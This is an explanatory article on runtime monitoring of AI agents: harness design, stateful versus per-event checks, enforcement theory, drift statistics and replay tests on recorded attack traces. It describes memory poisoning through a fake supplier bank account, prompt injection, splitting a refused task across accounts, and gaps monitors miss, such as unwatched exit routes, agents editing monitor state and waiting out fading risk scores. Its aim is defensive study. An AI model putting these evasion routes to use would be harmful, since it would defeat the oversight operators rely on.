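# Runtime monitoring of AI agents: detecting failures that build up across sessions

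## AI agents, their memory and the tools that watch them

Runtime monitoring of AI agents means checking, recording and restricting what an agent does while it works, rather than testing it before release. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a web browser, a command shell or a payment system. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and place orders, and some agents run for weeks and keep notes from one day to the next. An agent can mistakenly move money or delete files before anyone reads its output, so operators run software that inspects its steps.

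Much of the software that monitors AI agents inspects one step at a time. This works well against an obviously dangerous command, but less well against harm that arises only from several steps combined. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and a review of 87 papers conducted for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that best practices, validated methods and even common terms were still at an early stage. Vendors and researchers often use the same word for different things, so the basic terms need careful definition.

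### Model, harness, session and memory

A language model takes in text and returns text. According to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, the model by itself has no memory between calls and does not run in a loop. It can output a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry out the call.

The harness is the software outside the model that runs the tool calls, assembles the prompt each time the model runs, and reads and writes the agent's memory. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines the term for coding agents by four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of the text that enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one control that works even if the model disobeys. The last condition matters most for monitoring. A harness rule that holds every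 payment to an unknown account is such a control, but a line in the prompt forbidding those payments is not, because nothing happens if the model disregards it. The agent's policy is the set of rules that software outside the model enforces in this way.

A session is one continuous run of an agent. It has its own working context, the text that the model receives at each call. When a session grows too long for that context, the harness replaces earlier turns with a summary or a placeholder, which engineers call compaction. The full record can still be kept outside the context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that does this, where the session is an append-only log of everything that happened and the harness can fetch any part of it. The log may therefore still contain an instruction that the model no longer receives. Each logged step is an event, and the ordered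 record of events is a trace.

Persistent memory is text or records that an agent saves in one session and reads in later ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a simple version. The model writes notes to itself about corrections and preferences, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index at the start of every session. A sentence saved on Monday can therefore be in Thursday's prompt without anyone asking for it. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a bigger context is not a substitute for persistent memory, because its contents do not automatically carry over to future interactions.

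In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) divide an agent's state into four stores: the working context, the session history, persistent memory, and the environment the agent acts on. The harness moves content among these stores and to any sub-agents. Shah and Kathrotia identify eight kinds of transfer at which the harness can record or check the content.

### One tool call, from prompt to effect

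Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice. The harness combines the request with its standing instructions and list of tools, then sends everything to the model. A monitor can check the input at this point. Input also includes the text of the invoice and of any web page the agent reads. Such text can carry a prompt injection, which is a passage in a page, email or file that the model treats as an instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists user input, tool results and memory data together as material for input guardrails, which are automatic checks on input.

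The agent then reads its memory. With the tool documented in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the platform instructs the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else. The model sends a request to view a file, and the developer's application opens the file and returns the text, which it can filter or withhold. *ExpGuard* (2026) treats the memory read as an earlier chance to intervene than a check on actions, because the stored guidance has not yet entered the context.

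The model then returns a structured request containing the name of the payment tool, an account number and an amount. Before any money moves, the harness can check the request against its policy, pass it to a second model, or show it to a person. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a procedure in which the run records an interruption instead of executing the call. The application then approves or rejects the call, and the same run resumes from its saved state, much later if necessary.

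If the check lets the call through, the harness executes it and feeds the bank's confirmation back to the model as new input. The agent may then save a note about the supplier. The application carries out this memory write too, so a monitor can check it first. Anthropic tells developers to reject any path outside the memory directory and suggests stripping sensitive data before the file is written. Those checks cover where the note goes and what secrets it contains, but not whether it is true. Finally, the agent reports to the employee. An output monitor can check this report, and the log keeps a record of the events for later review.

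Some products cover several of these places. The local layer in *MAS-Guard* (2026) intercepts user inputs, tool registrations, tool calls, tool results and responses before they take effect, and runs several specialised checks on them in parallel.

A monitor can judge only what it can observe from where it is installed. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can reach the outside world and identifies which routes each of eight common monitoring arrangements covers. A gateway, a server between the harness and its remote tools, receives the full content of the requests that travel through it. It receives nothing when the agent starts a local program that opens its own connection. Five of the 15 routes, including jobs handed to the system's scheduler and processes that keep running after the call ends, are covered only by a monitor in the operating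 system's kernel. A kernel monitor covers nearly every route but does not record message content, so it can record that a process contacted a bank but not which account received the money. The experiments tested only four of the 15 routes, so most of the coverage findings rest on analysis of the designs.

Similar gaps exist inside a harness. OpenAI's development kit lets one agent hand work to another, but it runs input guardrails only for the first agent in the chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. A developer who wants to check every payment has to attach the check to the payment tool.

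### What per-event tools do

A per-event monitor judges each event, or each short context, without using earlier history. Content filters are the most familiar kind. Llama Guard, for instance, is a small language model trained to sort inputs and outputs into categories of harm. *AgentTrust* (2026) argues that Llama Guard's verdict on a command to erase a whole disk depends on the surrounding text rather than on the fact that the erasure is irreversible. It also finds that NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that can place rules around tool calls, uses keyword or classifier conditions that do not analyse sequences of steps. *AgentTrust* presents a competing tool, which is a reason for some caution, but both limits follow from how the filters work.

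Allow-lists check an agent's actions rather than its prose. A permission rule in Anthropic's Claude Code allows a tool call, denies it, or asks the user, based on the tool's name and a pattern in its arguments. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A purchasing agent might have a rule that permits payments to approved suppliers up to 10,000 dollars. These rules take little compute and give the same answer on the thousandth call as on the first.

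Threshold alerts come from older computer security. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) describes software that builds a profile of normal activity, such as the number of emails a user sends or the number of failed logins, and alerts an administrator when activity departs from it by a set margin. A cap on failed logins per hour requires a little history, in the form of a counter, while a cap on the size of one payment requires none. The guide also notes that if someone increases malicious activity slowly enough, a profile that adapts may come to accept it as normal.

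The same guide notes that tools that match single events against known patterns cannot remember earlier requests, so they miss an attack made of several events when none of them is a clear sign by itself. Agent security now faces the same problem. The limit is partly logical, because a monitor that receives only the latest event must give the same verdict on any two histories that end in that event. A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier events, sessions or accounts and uses it in later judgements. For network traffic, NIST identified the overhead of tracking many simultaneous sessions as the main drawback of the stateful approach.

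### Watching, blocking and auditing

The same check can be used to watch an agent, block its actions or audit them later. A monitor that watches raises an alert while the agent carries on, whereas one that blocks holds the action until the check has finished. In an audit, a person or program reconstructs what happened from the trace. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) similarly distinguishes guardrails that allow or block a proposed call, monitors that track information and state during the run, and verification of traces and side effects afterwards.

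Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated systems that monitor an agent's behaviour, flag what looks abnormal, and stop the run or call in a person. According to the paper, how much of this an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, whether they can be reversed, and what its design enables it to do. The paper counts payments as irreversible, along with deleting data and sending messages, so an alert an hour after a transfer is more useful for investigating the payment than for protecting the payer.

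Blocking an action until it has been checked takes time. OpenAI lets developers run an input check before the main agent starts or in parallel with it, and recommends running it in parallel when speed matters more than avoiding work the check might forbid. An audit is slower still, but it can use the entire trace, including what happened after the suspicious step. Its value depends on what was logged. Shah and Kathrotia observe that conventional traces record prompts and tool calls but not what happens as content moves between stores. Without provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and what it passed through, an auditor may learn that an account number came out of memory but not how it got in.

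### The purchasing agent

Suppose a company's purchasing agent reads a web page on Monday that lists a "new" bank account for a supplier, but the supplier did not write the page. The agent saves the account number to memory and the session ends. On Thursday, in a new session, an employee asks the agent to pay the supplier's $6,200 invoice. The agent finds the account number in its memory and sends the payment there, and the company's rules permit every step.

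| Day | Event | Per-event check | Why the event passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Agent reads the web page | Filter for instructions aimed at the model | The page only states a supposed fact |
| Monday | Agent saves the account number | Path rule and filter for secrets | The file is in the memory directory and has no password in it |
| Thursday | Agent reads the note | Content filter | The note looks like ordinary business information |
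| Thursday | Agent calls the payment tool | Approved suppliers, 10,000-dollar cap | The supplier is on the list and the sum is under the cap |
| Thursday | Agent reports to the employee | Output filter | The report contains nothing objectionable |

This is a case of memory poisoning, the planting of content in an agent's memory so that it misdirects later behaviour. It does not require a prompt injection, because the page contains no command. Lin and colleagues describe a general pattern in which a manipulated observation becomes a memory that steers a tool call days or weeks later, perhaps during a different task. A detector confined to a single turn cannot observe both the manipulated observation and the tool call.

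An allow-list of account numbers, instead of supplier names, would also stop the payment on Thursday, with no knowledge of what happened on Monday. But it would stop every honest change of account too, and somebody would have to look into each one. A harness that stored the note together with its source could be more selective and hold only payments whose account number came from a public web page, but it would need a reliable record of where the information came from.

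### Four ways in which harm builds up

The purchasing agent's mistake passed through its memory, but a series of ordinary calls can also cause harm within one session. For example, an agent might open a customer file, summarize it, and email the summary to an outside address. Each call can be a normal part of the agent's job, but together they leak customer data. To detect the leak, a monitor must connect the first call with the last.

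Unsafe accumulation in memory is more gradual. Lin and colleagues warn that a cluster of slightly biased memories may shift an agent's behaviour long before any one entry triggers a classifier. This can happen without an attacker. For example, a manager might approve express shipping for one urgent order and later for another, and the agent might save both approvals. Many systems periodically consolidate stored memories, merging them into fewer, more general ones, and the two notes may become a statement that the manager approves express shipping. That statement is broader than what the manager approved. A monitor needs the original notes to detect this, because the wording of the new entry doesn't show it.

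An agent can also lose a restriction when the harness compacts a long conversation into a summary. Anthropic warns that instructions given only in conversation may not survive compaction in Claude Code, whereas the harness rereads the project's main instruction file from disk. Suppose a user tells the agent at the start of a session to ask before spending more than 5,000 dollars, and many turns later the summary omits this instruction. If the agent then makes a 6,000-dollar purchase without asking, it violates nothing that remains in the model's context. A monitor can catch the violation only by keeping its own copy of the restriction.

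The remaining form is one task split across accounts. A person who expects a provider to refuse a task divides it into harmless-looking parts, gives each part to an agent under a different account, and assembles the results elsewhere. Even a perfect history of each account is not enough to detect this, because the evidence exists only in the combination. Network security has long used a related technique called correlation, in which a central server matches events from several sensors, for example those that share an internet address. According to the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, such servers can identify events that the individual sensors cannot. Matching accounts by their requests is harder, since many honest customers make similar requests.

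### Recall and false positive rate

Two numbers describe how well a monitor detects harm. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If an operator runs 1,000 sessions and 20 are harmful, a monitor that flags 15 of those 20 has a recall of 75%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 harmless sessions, its false positive rate is 5%. Even with this seemingly low rate, only 15 of the reviewers' 64 alerts, fewer than one in four, are real. Stricter settings, which flag more sessions, usually raise both numbers.

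A monitor's false positive rate depends on whether it is measured per event or per session, and a monitor with a very low rate per event can still flag too many harmless sessions to be useful. For example, if a monitor has a false positive rate of 1% per event and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless session of 200 events is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Recall has the same problem. If a tester labels the purchasing agent's events one by one, each may well be labeled "harmless", and a monitor that flags none of them gets a perfect score even though the money went to the wrong account. The same monitor misses the only harmful case if the tester labels the whole chain of events from Monday to Thursday.

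## What a monitor can decide in theory from single events and from histories

The purchasing agent's week has a harmful version and a harmless one. In the harmful version, the agent copies an account number from a web page that a thief wrote. In the harmless version, the supplier really has changed banks, and an employee gives the agent the same number from a signed letter. On Thursday, the agent makes the same call in both versions, a payment of $6,200 to that account. A monitor that receives only the call has to return the same verdict in both, so it either blocks an honest payment or lets the thief get the money. Choosing the verdict at random doesn't help, because a monitor that flags this call with probability p has a recall of p and a false positive rate of p on the pair.

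*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for agents that work through many separate runs. If everything a monitor observes has the same joint probability distribution under attack as in matching harmless work, its detection rate equals its false alarm rate, no matter how capable the monitor is. Perfect detection becomes possible if the monitor also receives evidence from outside those observations that differs between the two cases. The condition is strict because the observations include any memory the agent recalls. A monitor that starts afresh on Thursday could still tell the two weeks apart if the saved note carried a reliable record of its source. So a monitor does not always need a long memory of its own, but it does need to receive the information that distinguishes the two cases.

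Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, treats the same question as a matter of degree. For a given rate of missed violations, there is a lowest rate of wrongly blocked actions that any rule or combination of rules using the same information can achieve. More information never makes this best trade-off worse, but improves it only if the information bears on the decision. The result assumes that blocking an action doesn't change what the agent proposes next. An agent whose payment is blocked may well try something else, and Ray shows that data collected without a monitor may then not be enough to work out the trade-off.

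### Monitors that can only stop the agent

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) set out the basic theory of enforcement. It analysed mechanisms that observe a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can use the whole history up to that point, but it has no information about future steps or about what the program would have done under other circumstances.

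Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose every violation happens at a definite point in the trace and can't be repaired by any later action. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule has two states: it starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send a message. One bit of memory is therefore enough to stop the customer-file leak described earlier. But the rule is crude, because it also stops an agent that reads a price list and emails an employee about it.

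"Every payment eventually gets a receipt" is not a safety property, because a missing receipt could always arrive later. Adding a deadline of 30 steps makes it one, and a monitor can enforce the deadline by halting the agent before the thirty-first step. A deadline of 30 seconds is also a safety property, but a monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce it, because time passes even after the program stops. Rules about information flow are not safety properties, because a single trace is not enough to show whether they were broken. Whether an agent's report reveals a secret depends partly on what the report would have contained if the secret had been different. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, but this also stops some harmless runs.

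Computability also limits what a monitor can decide. According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a monitor that stops exactly the forbidden traces exists only if some algorithm can decide which finite traces are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, any monitor that stops every forbidden trace must also stop infinitely many permitted ones, and any monitor that stops no permitted trace must miss infinitely many forbidden ones. This limit matters little for a company's payment rules, which a short program can check.

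Schneider's practical assumptions are harder to satisfy. The monitor must receive every relevant step, be able to stop the agent, and keep its own state where the agent cannot write to it. A rule against sending covers only the ways to send that it lists, and Toyoda and colleagues' 15 routes out of an agent suggest that a developer could easily leave one off. An agent with shell access might also be able to edit the file where the monitor records that a read took place.

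### Monitors that can hold back or add actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors, called edit automata, that can suppress or insert actions as well as stop a program. The resulting run must obey the rule, and a run that already obeyed it must keep its meaning. How much the extra powers help depends on how strictly one reads the second requirement. If the monitor must let through each action of a run that obeys the rule before examining the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, edit automata can enforce only safety properties, just like monitors that can only stop the program.

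If the output only has to be equivalent to the original sequence of actions, an edit automaton can enforce any computable rule about single, finite runs. It withholds actions until the sequence so far satisfies the rule, then releases them together. In Ligatti and colleagues' market example, a customer who takes apples must pay for them. The monitor withholds the "take" action until the customer pays, then releases both actions together, so no outsider sees apples leave unpaid.

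An agent can rarely work this way throughout, because it needs the result of one action, such as a search, before it can choose the next. Ligatti and colleagues accept that the stricter reading is usually right for programs that wait for an action to return a value. Ray considers a gate that must decide on each irreversible call before it happens, and proves that such gates enforce strictly fewer policies than edit automata. The proof uses the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate cannot undo a payment if no confirmation follows, but blocking the payment would disrupt a run that obeys the rule, where the confirmation would have followed.

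A harness can recover some of the lost power by making fewer calls irreversible. If the payment tool only queues transfers for the bank to receive each evening, the supplier gets paid a few hours later, but the harness can wait for the confirmation and drop any transfer that lacks one.

### How much history a monitor needs

Storing every event takes a lot of space, so it helps to know what a monitor can safely discard. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that remember only which events they have allowed, not their order. This shallow history is enough to enforce several well-known policies. Under the Chinese Wall policy, for instance, a consultant who has opened one company's files may not open a competitor's. A purchasing agent could follow a similar rule about rival bidders' confidential quotes. Another policy classifies a program by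 its first actions, so a program that opens a network connection is treated as a browser and loses access to the user's files.

Fong proves that a monitor loses power if it records only which events have occurred and not their order. The proof uses four events and a policy that permits only the sequences a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c, along with their beginnings. The monitor holds the same set after a and b in either order. To permit both sequences, it must allow either c or d next, so it also admits a, b, d, c, which the policy forbids.

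The same thing can happen with payments if an approval counts only when it comes after the latest change to the supplier's account. "Change, approve, pay" is then acceptable, but "approve, change, pay" is not. The monitor can't tell them apart because it holds the same set of two events before each payment. Fong notes that attaching a position in time to every event removes this limitation, because the set then records the order.

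| Monitor | What it keeps | What it can do | A rule it can enforce | A rule it cannot enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-event | Nothing | Stop the agent | No payment above 10,000 dollars | No email after opening a customer file |
| Shallow-history (Fong) | Set of past events | Stop the agent | No email after opening a customer file | Approval must follow the latest change of account |
| Execution monitor (Schneider) | Full history | Stop the agent | Approval must follow the latest change of account | Every payment eventually gets a confirmation |
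| Edit automaton (Ligatti and colleagues) | Full history | Stop, withhold or insert actions | Every payment eventually gets a confirmation, if payments can wait | No report depends on a secret |

### Four classes of policy

These results concern abstract sequences of events. For agents, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) sorts policies by the information needed to reach a verdict.

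An action-local policy depends only on the current call, like the purchasing agent's 10,000-dollar cap. A relational policy also depends on data from earlier in the trace. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls, in which an agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The recipient's account number appears in the list of past transactions in the honest run, but only in the text of an email in the attacked run. A rule that permits transfers only to accounts on that list allows the honest run and flags the attacked one, but it also flags the first payment to any genuine new supplier.

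A time-bounded policy, which Kekatos and colleagues call "metric", depends on when earlier events happened. It might require an approval less than 24 hours old, or allow no more than two payments in six hours. A content-semantic policy depends on what free text means. For example, no rule about the order of tool calls can determine whether a web page's statement about a bank account is misleading.

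One policy can mix these classes. "Pay only after a manager approves" is relational, but applying it also requires judging whether an email reading "fine by me, if the price holds" is an approval. Ray makes a similar distinction between rules that software can check exactly, such as a cap on transfers, and conditions that only a fallible judge can evaluate, such as "contains personal data". Ray's enforcement guarantee takes the judge's answers as given, so even a correct rule will be misapplied when the judge is wrong.

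### Reading a temporal formula

Engineers can write relational and time-bounded policies in temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. Kekatos and colleagues use this formula for destructive actions:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The square means "at every point in the trace", ∀a means "for every object a", the arrow means "requires", and the filled diamond means "at this point or some earlier one". The whole formula means "at every point, for every object, if the agent destroys that object, then someone has already approved it". If the trace contains an approval for file A, then a deletion of file A, then a deletion of file B, a monitor raises an alarm only at the deletion of B. Without "for every object", the approval for A would also have covered B.

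The diamond has no time limit, so a year-old approval still satisfies the formula, and one approval covers any number of deletions of the same object. Adding a time limit excludes old approvals. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of data exports that require consent from the past 24 hours. With consent at hour 0, an export at hour 12 passes and one at hour 48 fails. If consent is renewed at hour 50, an export at hour 60 passes.

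Some existing rule engines for agents keep state and could make the same checks in ordinary code. A formula has the advantage that an auditor can read it and a general-purpose monitor, such as MonPoly, can evaluate it without new code for each application. Kekatos and colleagues also ran MonPoly on recorded agent traces.

### Why rates need arithmetic

Plain past-time logic has operators such as "previously", "once" and "since", which return true or false and don't add up values. This makes rates awkward to express, as Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking. A limit on a rate over a rolling window needs either a finite encoding or a language that can do arithmetic.

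A finite encoding expresses a count using only true-or-false conditions. "At least three refunds so far" is short to encode, because it means a refund now or earlier, another before it, and another before that. Encoding "at least 10 refunds in the last 100 steps" by listing every combination is impractical, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose which 10 steps are the refunds. Cleverer encodings are far shorter, but they amount to building a counter out of logical operations. If the window is an hour instead of 100 steps, there may be no fixed limit on how many events it can hold. Checking a limit on total spending requires the amounts as well as the number of payments.

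Several languages add the missing arithmetic. *Specification-Driven Predictive Business Process Monitoring* (2019) describes an extension of past-time logic that counts events but does not aggregate the values attached to them, so a rule written in it could limit the number of payments but not their total amount. *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2017) presents a language that computes quantities over sliding windows of real time. Since a window may contain any number of inputs, the monitor divides it into intervals and keeps a summary of each. If the output rate is fixed, engineers can then calculate in advance how much memory the monitor needs.

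A monitor needs only a running total for each recipient and day to enforce Ray's example of a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient. Such a cap would catch the purchasing agent if it got around its $10,000 limit by paying one supplier $6,000 twice in an afternoon.

### Detecting a slow drift

Fixed limits work when an operator knows how much is too much, but an agent can also change gradually without breaking any of them. The agent described earlier saved two approvals of express shipping for urgent orders and later merged them into a general permission. Its spending on express shipping might rise a little in every session, with no single session looking odd.

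Suppose a monitor scores each session for this spending in standard deviations above the usual average, and the merged memory raises the mean score from 0 to 0.5. A one-sided three-sigma rule raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds 3. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a harmless session triggers a false alarm with probability 0.00135, or about once in 740 sessions. After the shift, the probability of an alarm rises only to 0.0062, so the rule takes about 161 sessions on average to detect the shift.

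The cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, keeps small pieces of evidence and adds them together:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here x_t is the score of session t, and k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts from each score so that ordinary variation does not accumulate. The sum starts at 0 and never falls below it. With k = 0.5, scores of 0.9, 1.4, 0.2 and 1.3 produce sums of 0.4, 1.3, 1.0 and 1.8. None of those scores would trigger the three-sigma rule, but the sum is already more than a third of the way to a threshold of h = 5.

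With these settings, the monitor raises a false alarm about once every 940 sessions and catches the shift after about 38. For an agent that runs ten sessions a day, that is about four days instead of 16, with slightly fewer false alarms. Both figures come from a standard approximation that uses b = h + 1.166, where the added 1.166 allows for the sum overshooting the threshold. Without a shift, the average wait for an alarm is about 2(e^b − b − 1), or 940 sessions. After a shift of 0.5, the higher mean exactly cancels k, and random variation carries the sum to the threshold in about b² sessions, or 38.

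An operator who knows what size of shift to expect can improve the settings further. By the same approximation, lowering k to 0.25 and raising h to about 8.5 keeps the false alarm rate almost unchanged and shortens the delay to about 31 sessions. The three-sigma rule remains useful for sudden jumps, since a single score of 4 triggers it but adds only 3.5 to the sum when k is 0.5. An operator can run both and accept the combined false alarms.

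These figures assume that scores are independent and the baseline is stable. Persistent memory can make an agent's scores dependent, because one saved note can affect every later session. If consecutive scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the variance of a long sum is about three times what it would be under independence. High scores then cluster, and false alarms become much more frequent.

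The baseline is also likely to move. A new model version, a new tool or the end of the financial year can change an agent's behaviour for harmless reasons. If the harmless mean rises by only a quarter of a standard deviation, the average gap between false alarms falls from 940 sessions to about 140, by the same approximation. Re-estimating the baseline often would avoid this, but the new baseline could then include the drift that the monitor is supposed to detect. NIST noted this danger in adaptive profiles of network traffic. It would be safer to reset the baseline only after a known change, and to check a sample of sessions by hand before accepting the new baseline.

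A cumulative sum also loses past evidence. Eight sessions with a score of 0 bring a sum of 4 back to 0. This is desirable if the sum rose through random variation, but not if it rose because of firm evidence of an attack. Wu and colleagues prove that if a risk score shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step, an attacker need only wait a constant number of steps for it to fall below the monitor's threshold, however long the agent runs. For example, a score of 0.9 that loses a tenth of its value at each step falls below a threshold of 0.5 after six quiet steps.

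The remedy treats two kinds of evidence differently. Uncertain risk scores may fade, but once the agent's loop breaks a definite rule, such as by accepting a memory whose trust level rose without authorization, the monitor permanently stops the fading. The same division seems sensible for the purchasing agent, where unusual spending can fade from the record but an unverified account number should remain suspect until someone checks it.

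### When harmful sessions are rare

Fewer than one in four alerts were real in the earlier example, and the share falls much further when harm is rarer. Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem in intrusion detection around the turn of the century, and the same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose 10 of an operator's 100,000 sessions are harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful sessions and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real.

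Better recall hardly changes this, because a monitor that caught all 10 harmful sessions would still raise 1,000 false alerts. For half of the alerts to be real at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alert per 11,000 harmless sessions.

A second check on the flagged sessions would leave about 8 real alerts and 10 false ones if it had the same recall and false positive rate as the first monitor and its errors were independent of the first monitor's. Independence is hard to achieve because two language models that read the same transcript are likely to be misled by some of the same things. By Ray's result, no combination of checks that use only the transcript can beat the best trade-off that the transcript allows. A second check that looks up where an account number came from adds information that the transcript may lack. Access to that information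 is a better reason to keep histories than a general hope that more context will help.

### What existing security tools already do

Companies have run stateful monitors for decades, so a security engineer might object that none of this is new. The correlation servers described earlier can, for example, raise an alert when many failed logins precede a successful one from an unfamiliar country. User behaviour analytics keeps an activity profile for each account and often compares it with the profiles of colleagues in similar jobs. Provenance-graph intrusion detection uses operating-system logs to graph which processes read and wrote which files and network connections, so an analyst can trace a suspicious connection back to the download that started it.

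The objection is largely right about what these tools can do. They already store events, join them across systems, apply time windows and trace effects back to causes, so an operator of agents would be unwise to rebuild all of that. The tools' main weakness is in the events they usually receive.

In the purchasing agent example, a provenance graph can connect Monday's web page to the harness process, the process to the memory file, and the file to Thursday's connection with the bank. But the same process and perhaps the same file also handle every honest supplier. If the graph treats each output as depending on everything the process read earlier, it links every payment to every earlier web page and gives an analyst little reason to prefer one link to another. The language model makes this worse because it mixes its inputs in one context, and operating-system logs do not record which passage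 led to which call.

Behaviour analytics is harder to apply to agents than to people because it is less clear whose behaviour a profile should describe. A person's account usually has one user with fairly steady habits. An agent may work under an employee's account or a shared service account, switch from paying invoices to writing code when its instructions change, and behave differently after a model update. A profile broad enough to cover all of this may be too loose to reveal a gradual change, while a separate profile for each task and model version is based on less data.

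Correlation rules would need the least change, provided the harness logs the right facts. In a study of tool-using agents, Kekatos and colleagues propose a log format with twelve fields for every event, including the session, the recipient, the source of the data, the identifier of any approval and the trust domain. If the harness fills in those fields reliably, a conventional rule could connect Thursday's payment to Monday's note and hold the transfer until an employee had phoned the supplier.

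## Tests on recorded and fault-injected agent logs

A rule that holds a suspicious transfer can work only if the log contains the facts it refers to. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested how well agent logs meet this condition. Kekatos and colleagues ran temporal-logic rules over attacks that other researchers had recorded. Shah and Kathrotia built a harness layer that keeps much fuller records, injected faults into agent runs, and compared how many faults the fuller records and ordinary logs revealed. In both studies, ordinary logs did not record approvals, and monitors that relied on those logs flagged a lot of legitimate work.

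### Replaying recorded attacks

Researchers replay a trace by feeding it to a monitor one event at a time and noting where the monitor raises an alarm. No agent is running during the replay, so they can test many rules on the same behaviour, but they cannot observe how an agent would react to a blocked call.

Kekatos and colleagues relied mostly on two public collections of traces. AgentDojo contains runs in which agents handle bank accounts, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work, and some of the text they read contains a prompt injection. The main analysis covers 123 benign runs and 6,680 attacked runs of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The agent carried out the attacker's task in 1,931 of the attacked runs. STAC contains 483 attack chains, each a series of ordinary-looking tool calls that leads up to a harmful one. It has no benign runs, so it can be used to measure recall but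 not false positives.

The researchers wrote five general rules, which they call obligations. Each requires an approval before a certain type of risky action. The table gives the results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo.

| Action that needs an earlier approval | Examples of keywords | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or cancelling something | delete, remove, revoke | 15.9% | 4.1% |
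| Switching off a protection | disable, unlock, bypass | 0% | 0% |
| Committing money | transfer, payment, purchase | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Sending data out | share, upload, forward | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| Operating or configuring a system | execute, adjust, install | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| Any of the five | | 70.1% | 29.3% |

A run can break several rules, so the rows add up to more than the total. The rule about switching off protections never raised an alarm because the AgentDojo tasks include no tools for doing that.

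### From tool calls to events

A monitor such as MonPoly cannot apply these rules to raw tool calls, so a program first translated each call into an event of a known type by searching the tool's name for keywords. In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion`, and deletes the entry. The program drops the search and the read, and records the third call as an approval and the fourth as a destructive action. MonPoly raises no alarm because a recorded approval precedes the deletion.

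This is a miss, since every STAC chain is an attack. The tool's name contains "confirm", but the agent made that call itself, and the name doesn't prove that a person agreed to anything.

Keyword matching also caused errors. The original list treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. Because "slack" contains those letters, the program counted 595 calls that added people to a Slack workspace or removed them as approvals, which switched off every later rule in the same run. It also misclassified read-only lookups as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised recall on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the false positive rate from 31.7% to 29.3%. The researchers made the corrections after getting the first results, but they published both sets of figures.

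The program's main label matched the hand-assigned label for 47 of 54 tool names. With alternative translations, recall on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and the false positive rate from 26.0% to 43.9%. Translations that caught more attacks also flagged more legitimate work. An operator could avoid much of this guesswork by requiring developers to declare each tool's type when they connect it to the harness.

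### What the five rules caught

The rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks and 36 of the 123 benign runs. Because there were so few benign runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is wide, from 22% to 38%. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for sorting runs for human review, but not for blocking. If the rates carried over to the earlier example of 100,000 sessions with 10 harmful ones, reviewers would get about seven real alerts and 29,300 false ones.

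Banking tasks in AgentDojo produced 19 of the 36 false alarms but made up only 24 of the 123 benign runs. In these tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, because making payments is a banking agent's normal work. In the travel tasks, they flagged just 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs. A single average is therefore a poor guide to how the rules would perform for a particular business. Recall also varied by model, from 48.4% to 91.7% across 22 models without added defences.

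On STAC, MonPoly flagged the harmful last call in 347 of the 483 chains, or 71.8%. Three other programs flagged the same number: the researchers' own, a mathematically verified version of MonPoly, and an independently built monitor called DejaVu. This agreement is good evidence that the software evaluated the formulas correctly, but not that the formulas describe harm well. Most of the missed chains ended in actions outside the five types, such as changes to a spam filter or a calendar.

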